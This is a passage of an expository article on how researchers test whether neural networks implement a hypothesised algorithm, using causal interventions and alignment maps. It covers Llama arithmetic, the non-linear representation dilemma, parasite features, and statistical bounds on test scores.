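| Causal mediation analysis | The input and a group of neurons | Input → group → output |
| Ablation | A component, for example by setting it to zero | Input → output ← whether the component is intact |

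Path patching is a variant of activation patching in which the copied state comes from a run with an intervention. The framework also covers activation steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, and sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large set.

Network A illustrates mediation analysis. Changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 9) raises the output from 6 to 18, a total effect of 12. Running the new input with the old value of H₁ gives 3 + 9 = 12, so the indirect effect through H₁ is 18 − 12 = 6. Running the old input with the new H₁ also gives 12, so the direct effect, which bypasses H₁, is 6 as well. The chain in the table is correct only if the direct effect is zero, so it is incorrect for Network A, where H₂ carries the remaining 6.

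Ablation tests the weaker claim that H₁ affects the output. Setting H₁ to zero for the input (1, 2, 3) changes the output from 6 to 3 in network A and from 6 to 1 in network B. H₁ therefore affects the output in both networks, but determining what it holds also requires an algorithm's prediction.

### Addition in a language model

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these methods to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so the model might add by moving around this circle. It might instead add ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and then convert 14 to February.

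The experiment used four tasks: months, weekdays, hours of the day, and plain sums such as 6 + 8. For steps no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. For each task, DAS searched the activations at the last word of the question for the starting point, the step and the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

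The results changed sharply at layer 18. Just before that layer's main block of neurons, accuracy for the starting point and the step was above 95% in the three cyclic tasks. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while accuracy for the answer reached 100%. This indicates where the model combines the two inputs, but not how, because both hypotheses have the same three variables.

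To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues copied activations between tasks:

- Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February if the model uses ordinary sums. Such predictions were correct in at least 40% of cases for each cyclic task, and about as often as the model's normal answers for months.
- Copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum should produce 14. Over 60% of such interventions on months produced the predicted sum, counting cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. None produced a month.

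The second experiment also distinguished between sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21. In questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of interventions still revealed the correct sum. The model often seems to add correctly and then fail to convert the sum to a month.

Further evidence comes from how the activations represent the sums. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition and found circular patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal arithmetic better than a cycle of 12 or 7. When they set these patterns to a different sum, the answers to the cyclic questions changed as predicted. They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block at layer 18. The circle of months did not appear at the last word until layers 22 to 25.

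The evidence for ordinary addition is strong because several kinds of test support it, although the transfer between tasks is far from perfect. The researchers also had to make the circular patterns ten times larger than normal to change the answers. They think this suggests that the patterns alone may not fully override the model's later processing.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Studies that use different models and tasks cannot show which search method works best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks tests methods for locating causal variables. Each submission specifies a place in the network and a way of splitting the activations there into features. The benchmark then intervenes on the features and measures whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

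DAS performed best on this track, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the original neurons. The comparison favours DAS in one respect, because DAS trains on examples of the variable being tested, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about that variable. Still, the result suggests that the features people find meaningful need not be the units a network uses to compute.

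Later that year, a public competition used the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with non-linear components substantially improved results on the causal-variable track. Some of the gain may come from variables that a rotation misses, since a rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions. But a more flexible map can also fit an algorithm that the network does not use, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

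### How certain a score is

For three digits one can test all million pairs, but for a language model only a sample. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite recent arguments that interpretability should produce falsifiable and reproducible claims. Asiaee deals with the statistical part of this problem.

An evaluator first has to specify the distributions over inputs and interventions that the score averages over. A test that swaps each high-level variable with probability 0.1 measures agreement under mild changes, and raising the probability to 0.5 makes the test much more severe, so the same network can score differently on the two tests.

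With the distributions fixed, standard results give a margin of error. If each of n independent tests has a score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A margin of one point requires about 18,400 tests.

This formula assumes that the evaluator chose n in advance. People often look at the results as they arrive and may stop when the score looks good, which biases it upwards. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, margins that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version widens the margin after 1,000 tests to 9.5 points. A more refined version adapts to how much the scores vary, and reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

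An evaluator may also want to concentrate on suspected failures, which finds problems faster but makes the unweighted average too low. Asiaee proposes drawing some tests from the stated distribution and the rest from the suspicious cases, then giving over-sampled cases less weight. If half the tests come from each source, no test has a weight above 2, and the weighted average still estimates the original quantity.

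Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits and to proposed circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Some claims of high agreement held up, but some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

These guarantees assume a given alignment map and tests that were not used to choose it, so they would not apply to the 2023 scores from the training pairs.

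### What a high score leaves open

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that perfect accuracy for all variables shows that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. Perfect accuracy shows this only for the interventions on which it was measured. Suppose that in network A, H₁ equals a + b up to 18 and stays at 18 for larger sums. The network still scores 100% on all million pairs of inputs made up of digits, but for the input (12, 9, 3) it outputs 21 instead of 24.

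Another problem is that an intervention can create internal states that no input produces. Suppose network D has three neurons P, Q and T that all equal a + b, and a fourth that equals c. A neuron in the next layer computes P − Q, and the output is T + c + (P − Q). This neuron is 0 on every input, so deleting it would change no answers, and P would then have no effect. But if we copy P from the source (4, 5, 9) to the base (1, 2, 3), P − Q becomes 9 − 3 = 6 and the output is 3 + 3 + 6 = 12, as the algorithm predicts. P scores 100% on all million pairs, although it plays no part in how the network normally adds.

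*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about states of this kind. It describes DAS as dividing the activations into one part for each variable and a leftover part that has no effect on behaviour. In network D, P − Q belongs to the leftover part as long as nobody intervenes, but copying P alone makes it affect behaviour. A researcher can check for this problem by testing whether the activations after an intervention resemble those on ordinary inputs. The enlarged circular patterns in the Llama study would probably fail this test, but copying activations between questions is less likely to create extreme values.

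Scores between chance and 100% are hard to interpret. In a task with two equally common answers, an intervention that does nothing can agree with the algorithm half the time. A score of 75% might therefore mean that the algorithm describes half the cases perfectly and the other half no better than guessing, or that it is moderately unreliable everywhere. Reporting accuracy separately for different kinds of input would help distinguish these two possibilities. It would also help to report separately the pairs for which the algorithm predicts a changed answer.

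Even a perfect score may not show that the network calculates the variable as a separate step. Suppose a hidden layer copies a, b and c, and the output neuron adds all three at once. If we match S with the first two neurons and copy both from the source, the output is always right, because those two neurons determine a + b. The algorithm is then a correct summary of the network, even though the network never adds a and b before adding c. Copying a alone would show that the layer still holds the separate numbers, just as the second rotation showed that BERT still held the separate words.

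Finally, part of a score can come from the search itself. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solved hierarchical equality no better than chance. No rotation raised the interchange accuracy in small networks, but the accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a larger space contains more random structure for the search to use. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But it also means a high score in a large network is convincing only if the same search scores much lower on an untrained network of the same size. If the alignment map is not restricted at all, even to rotations, the test can become trivial.

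## Why unrestricted mappings make the test trivial

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, but the definition of an alignment map allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, such unrestricted maps can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy therefore does not show which algorithm the network uses.

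### One network, any algorithm

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network adds three digits a, b and c using two hidden neurons:

- H₁ = 100a + 10b + c
- H₂ = a + b + c
- Output = H₂

H₁ is the three digits read as one number, and it has no effect on the output. The network adds all three digits in one step and never calculates S = a + b. We can still construct an alignment map under which it passes every test for S:

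1. For every ordinary input, let the map turn (H₁, H₂) into (Y₁, Y₂) = (H₁, H₁). The base (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123), and the source (4, 5, 9) becomes (459, 459). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
2. Match S with Y₁. For example, Y₁ = 459 means that S = 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Copy Y₁ from the source to the base, which gives (459, 123). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for.
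4. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. Let (459, 123) stand for H₁ = 1,459,123 and H₂ = 12, so that the network outputs 12.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs gives an accuracy of 100%. The new value of H₁ is always a 1 followed by the digits of the source and the base, so no two pairs produce the same activations, and no pair produces the activations of an ordinary input. We can make the map invertible everywhere by matching the remaining points one-to-one in any way.

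The same trick works for an odder algorithm, which calculates Q = a − b and then adds 2b + c. For this base and source it predicts (4 − 5) + 4 + 3 = 6, so we replace H₂ = 12 with H₂ = 6 in step 4. This changes only the answers stored in the map, not the network.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs, including runs that themselves contain such interventions. Sutter and colleagues prove that some alignment map makes the network and the algorithm agree under all of them, given five assumptions:

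- **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
- **Input-injectivity.** In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- **Output-surjectivity.** For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer would make the network produce that output, with no tie for the most probable one.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
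- **Correctness.** The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof generalises the steps above, going through the network layer by layer. It first relabels the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies all of them, which is possible because the activations to be labelled are countable and the real numbers are not. By injectivity, each coordinate then determines the input and any earlier interventions, and therefore the value of the algorithm's variable. The spare coordinate preserves this information for later layers. When an intervention combines coordinates from different inputs, the map assigns the combination to unused activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, which exist by surjectivity. When there is no intervention, the network gives the algorithm's answer because it is assumed to be correct.

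Injectivity ensures that a layer contains all the information needed to work out the algorithm's answer, and surjectivity ensures that the rest of the network can produce that answer. The map performs the calculation in between, so the test result doesn't depend on how the network normally gets from that information to an answer.

If a layer is not injective, the test can fail even when the map is unrestricted. Network B from the previous section has the hidden neurons b + c and a. The sources (4, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 1) produce the same activations, but S is 5 for the first and 6 for the second, so no map of that layer can give the right prediction for both. An unrestricted test can therefore show that a layer has lost some information, but not which of the remaining information the network uses.

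Injectivity is plausible for language models, which are usually transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers are almost surely injective before training if their weights and activations are exact real numbers. Other networks can map different inputs to the same activations, for instance because many replace negative activations with zero, but the small networks in the experiments showed no such collisions. Surjectivity can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary, though earlier research suggests that language models can produce nearly all their tokens in practice.

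Rounding is a further complication because a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values. On a real computer, one such coordinate cannot identify every possible sentence, although several together could distinguish far more. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

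### Learning the maps in practice

To find out whether such maps are learnable, they repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered over 99% of inputs correctly. They compared three kinds of alignment map:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search chooses which neurons to match with each variable.
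- Linear maps are rotations, as in the original experiment, possibly combined with a reflection.
- Non-linear maps are reversible neural networks. Each step changes one part of the activations by adding a function of the rest, so one can undo it by subtracting.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, accuracy for the two equality checks fell sharply in the third layer, much as in the 2023 study. With a ten-layer non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The 2023 result seemed to show where the network represents the two equalities, but this pattern disappears with the more powerful map.

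For one algorithm, which copies the first object and then calculates the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations do encode the first object's identity, but that the reversible network was too small to extract it.

The most powerful maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. The theorem does not apply to these networks because they violate its correctness assumption. Correctness matters less in practice because the tests copy values from a different input, so the map can produce the right answer. If the values came from the same input, an invertible map would change nothing and the network would give its usual wrong answer.

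The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", a language model should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person. If we copy this variable's value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben".

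Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map of the middle layer, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder to extract.

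The map's complexity was more informative than its accuracy, because simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training, and a four-layer map also did well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance on the task, and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

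### The non-linear representation dilemma

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but can miss variables that a network uses. Suppose a network represents a symbol by the direction of a point in the plane and the symbol's position in a list by the point's distance from the origin. Symbol A in position 1 is at (1, 0), and symbol B in position 2 is at (0, 10). Copying only the position from B to A should give (10, 0).

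If we use distance and angle as coordinates, we only need to replace the distance 1 with 10. No rotation can do this, because copying one rotated coordinate never produces (10, 0), and copying both gives (0, 10), which also changes the symbol. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found this kind of representation in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A test limited to linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but a test that allows any map finds every variable in nearly every network. Choosing a class of maps therefore means assuming something about how the network encodes information, which is often what the test was supposed to reveal.

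How serious this is depends on how often large models use non-linear representations, and researchers disagree about what counts as one. Sutter and colleagues count the circle on which language models represent the days of the week as non-linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, count it as a multidimensional linear feature, because a rotation can isolate the plane containing the circle. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. This is only weak evidence that such variables are rare, because most searches have used linear maps.

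### Why linear maps can also mislead

Even a linear map can connect parts of a network that normally have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly by some unknown method, and that one of its layers contains two quantities:

- G is 1 if adding the ones digits requires carrying a one, and −1 otherwise. Nothing later in the network depends on G.
- P is 0 on every ordinary input. Raising it above 1 would make the answer 10 too high, and lowering it below −1 would make the answer 10 too low.

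If the network uses a carry variable, as hypothesized, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81.

Let Y₁ = G and Y₂ = P − G, an invertible linear map of (G, P). For 27 + 64, (G, P) = (1, 0), so (Y₁, Y₂) = (1, −1). Replacing Y₁ with its value from the other sum, −1, gives (−1, −1), so G = −1 and P = −2. The answer falls to 81, as predicted. Copying a carry in the other direction raises P to 2 and adds 10 to the answer. The accuracy is perfect, even though the network does not use G to add.

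A rotation narrowly fails here because copying one rotated coordinate changes P by at most 1. If the thresholds were 0.9 and −0.9, a 45-degree rotation would be enough.

Makelov and colleagues called this problem an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). In their account, the illusion involves two directions. One separates the inputs but cannot affect the output, and the other could affect the output but is dormant on ordinary inputs. Copying activations along a direction between the two turns a difference in the first into a change in the second. They concluded that such a result does not faithfully describe the network.

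Wu and colleagues disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), arguing that a genuine representation can also include a component that later layers ignore. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) For example, suppose one layer writes a variable V equally to two neurons, and the next layer reads only the second. The direction that stores V then lies partly along the first neuron, which has no effect, but copying along that direction still changes V correctly.

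The reply shows that an ineffective component is not enough to discredit a result, but the two examples still differ. In the second, the neuron that affects the output already varies with V on ordinary inputs, whereas P in the addition network varies only when someone intervenes.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) generalise the illusion in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by linking a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Neither direction has to be idle, since the network may use the first for another purpose and the second may be active on some ordinary inputs. They prove that an invertible linear map can always link the two if the groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction and each group is compact enough compared with its distance from the steering thresholds.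 A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations.

They then looked for parasite features in two language models. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates, so the maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

The first task used a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. In Pythia-1b, changing the subject's gender had a strong effect on the verb with the maps and a weaker one with rotations. This result is harmless in itself because nobody would propose such an algorithm.

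The second task was more worrying because it used the carry variable in two-digit addition, which the MIB benchmark includes as a plausible hypothesis. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps found it.

They checked their finding by moving the activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane and recording the model's answers. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. But for a real grammatical rule, that a verb agrees in number with its subject, inputs lay in the regions where the model produced their own outputs.

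They also removed the plane for the carry variable. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The model therefore seems to add without it. This evidence is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and accuracy was slightly lower than after removing random planes.

Restricting the maps is still useful, since using rotations did not reveal the carry variable. But the class of allowed maps would have to exclude parasite features while including every genuine representation, and there may be no such class. A successful linear test therefore needs a further check, such as whether ordinary inputs already lie where the proposed variable implies they should.

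### Testing the map on new inputs

Another proposal is to require the map to work on inputs outside its training data. This would exclude a map that only stores the answers for particular pairs, since it would have no answers for new ones.

However, Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out data, and the maps for random language models still scored 100%. A map can do this without memorising individual pairs. In the digit example, a short rule that adds the source's first two digits to the base's third could replace the 999,000 stored answers. The map would then contain the algorithm itself and work for every new pair.

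The learned maps had low accuracy on a harder test, in which the training and test sentences shared no names. They had learned something that applied to new sentences with familiar names but not to new names. Changing the kind of input therefore appears to be a better test than only holding some inputs back.

Testing whether the map generalises would not catch every spurious result. In the addition network, G indicates whether there is a carry for every pair of numbers, so the linear map also works for every pair. Generalisation is good evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence against parasite features.

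### Charging for complexity

The Pythia results suggest a third remedy, which is to judge a match by both its accuracy and the complexity of the map. The map that finds S in network C from the previous section needs only one number, the angle of rotation. The map for the network at the start of this section has to include a rule for calculating the answer. When a map is as complex as the algorithm it is supposed to reveal, the map itself could be performing the entire computation.

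Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are separate models that predict a quantity from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the quantity itself, just as a powerful alignment map can learn the task. Proposed remedies included testing whether the probe could also memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring the shortest description of the probe and the data together. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never agreed on a solution.

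They see no principled way to decide how heavily to penalise complexity in alignment maps. As with simplified models in general, the best choice depends on how much accuracy one would give up for a simpler description. Intuitively, they think the Pythia results favour linear representations, because the accuracy of linear maps follows the model's own performance, but they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

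Comparing trained with untrained models, as the 2023 study did, avoids some of the difficulty. If a one-layer map succeeds only on the trained model, training must have made the variable easier to extract, but this does not show that the model uses the variable.

### Does everything implement every computation?

Philosophers faced this problem decades before researchers ran such tests on neural networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, under simple accounts of computation, implementing a program is trivial. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B and A, while a rock warming in the sun passes through three different physical states. If we label the first and third physical states A and the second B, the rock appears to run the program.

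David Chalmers responded with a stricter account, which requires a system's separate parts to correspond to parts of the computation and have the same causal relations. This excludes the rock, because the labels do not cover what would have happened if it had started in another state. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because the networks it describes meet similar requirements. The mappings match separate variables and give the right answers under interventions.

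They illustrate the difficulty with a small circuit for hierarchical equality. D₁ equals 1 if the first pair of objects match, and D₂ equals 1 if the final answer is yes. The circuit calculates D₂ directly from all four objects and copies it to the output, so D₁ has no effect. But we can redescribe the circuit using two new variables:

- B₁ = D₁
- B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ now equals 1 exactly when the second pair matches, although no part of the circuit compares that pair separately. If both pairs match, all these variables equal 1. Setting B₁ to 0 while keeping B₂ at 1 means setting both D₁ and D₂ to 0. The output then changes to "no", as it would in an algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results.

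Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements this algorithm relative to the chosen class of maps. They accept this even for an unrestricted class, because anyone who has the map can use it to control the system exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict how the system will behave on unfamiliar inputs, after further training, or in a task with no precise boundaries.

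For example, suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. A mapping built around the original answers would give us no reason to expect this. In work by Huang and colleagues (2025), variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on new versions of a task.

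This answer makes the theorem less alarming, but a version of the dilemma remains. The prediction is reliable only if the variables are native to the way the system works, and we still need to know which maps reveal native variables. The authors expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. They also understate the practical problem when they say that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. In the experiments, the networks failed only for the algorithm that copies the first object and reached high accuracy for the others.

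### When several explanations fit

Even with a restricted map, a test may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several parts of it. The network in the previous section that copies a, b and c and then adds all three at once is a simple example. Even with uncomplicated maps, the neurons that copy a and b pass the test for S = a + b, and the neurons that copy b and c pass the test for T = b + c.

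This problem differs from that of parasite features, because a network could match only one algorithm and still do so through a spurious connection. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that two models can agree exactly about every corresponding intervention, and this still doesn't show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction adds that information by assigning each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, but several assignments may work.

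Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore ask the narrower question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method creates a variant of the first network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether the first network's activations are more similar to the variant's or to the second network's, and repeats the comparison starting from the second network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be equally common, and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

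They first tested the method on 600 small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks implemented six known algorithms. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01.

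They also compared language models on indirect object identification. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This pattern is consistent with earlier findings that the two families use different components for the task. If such scores are reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family.

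The method does not require a proposed algorithm, so researchers do not have to choose between several that fit. But it measures similarity by how well a linear function maps one network's activations to the other's. Two networks that use the same algorithm could therefore score low if they encode its variables in different non-linear ways. Allowing arbitrary functions, however, would make nearly all networks look alike.
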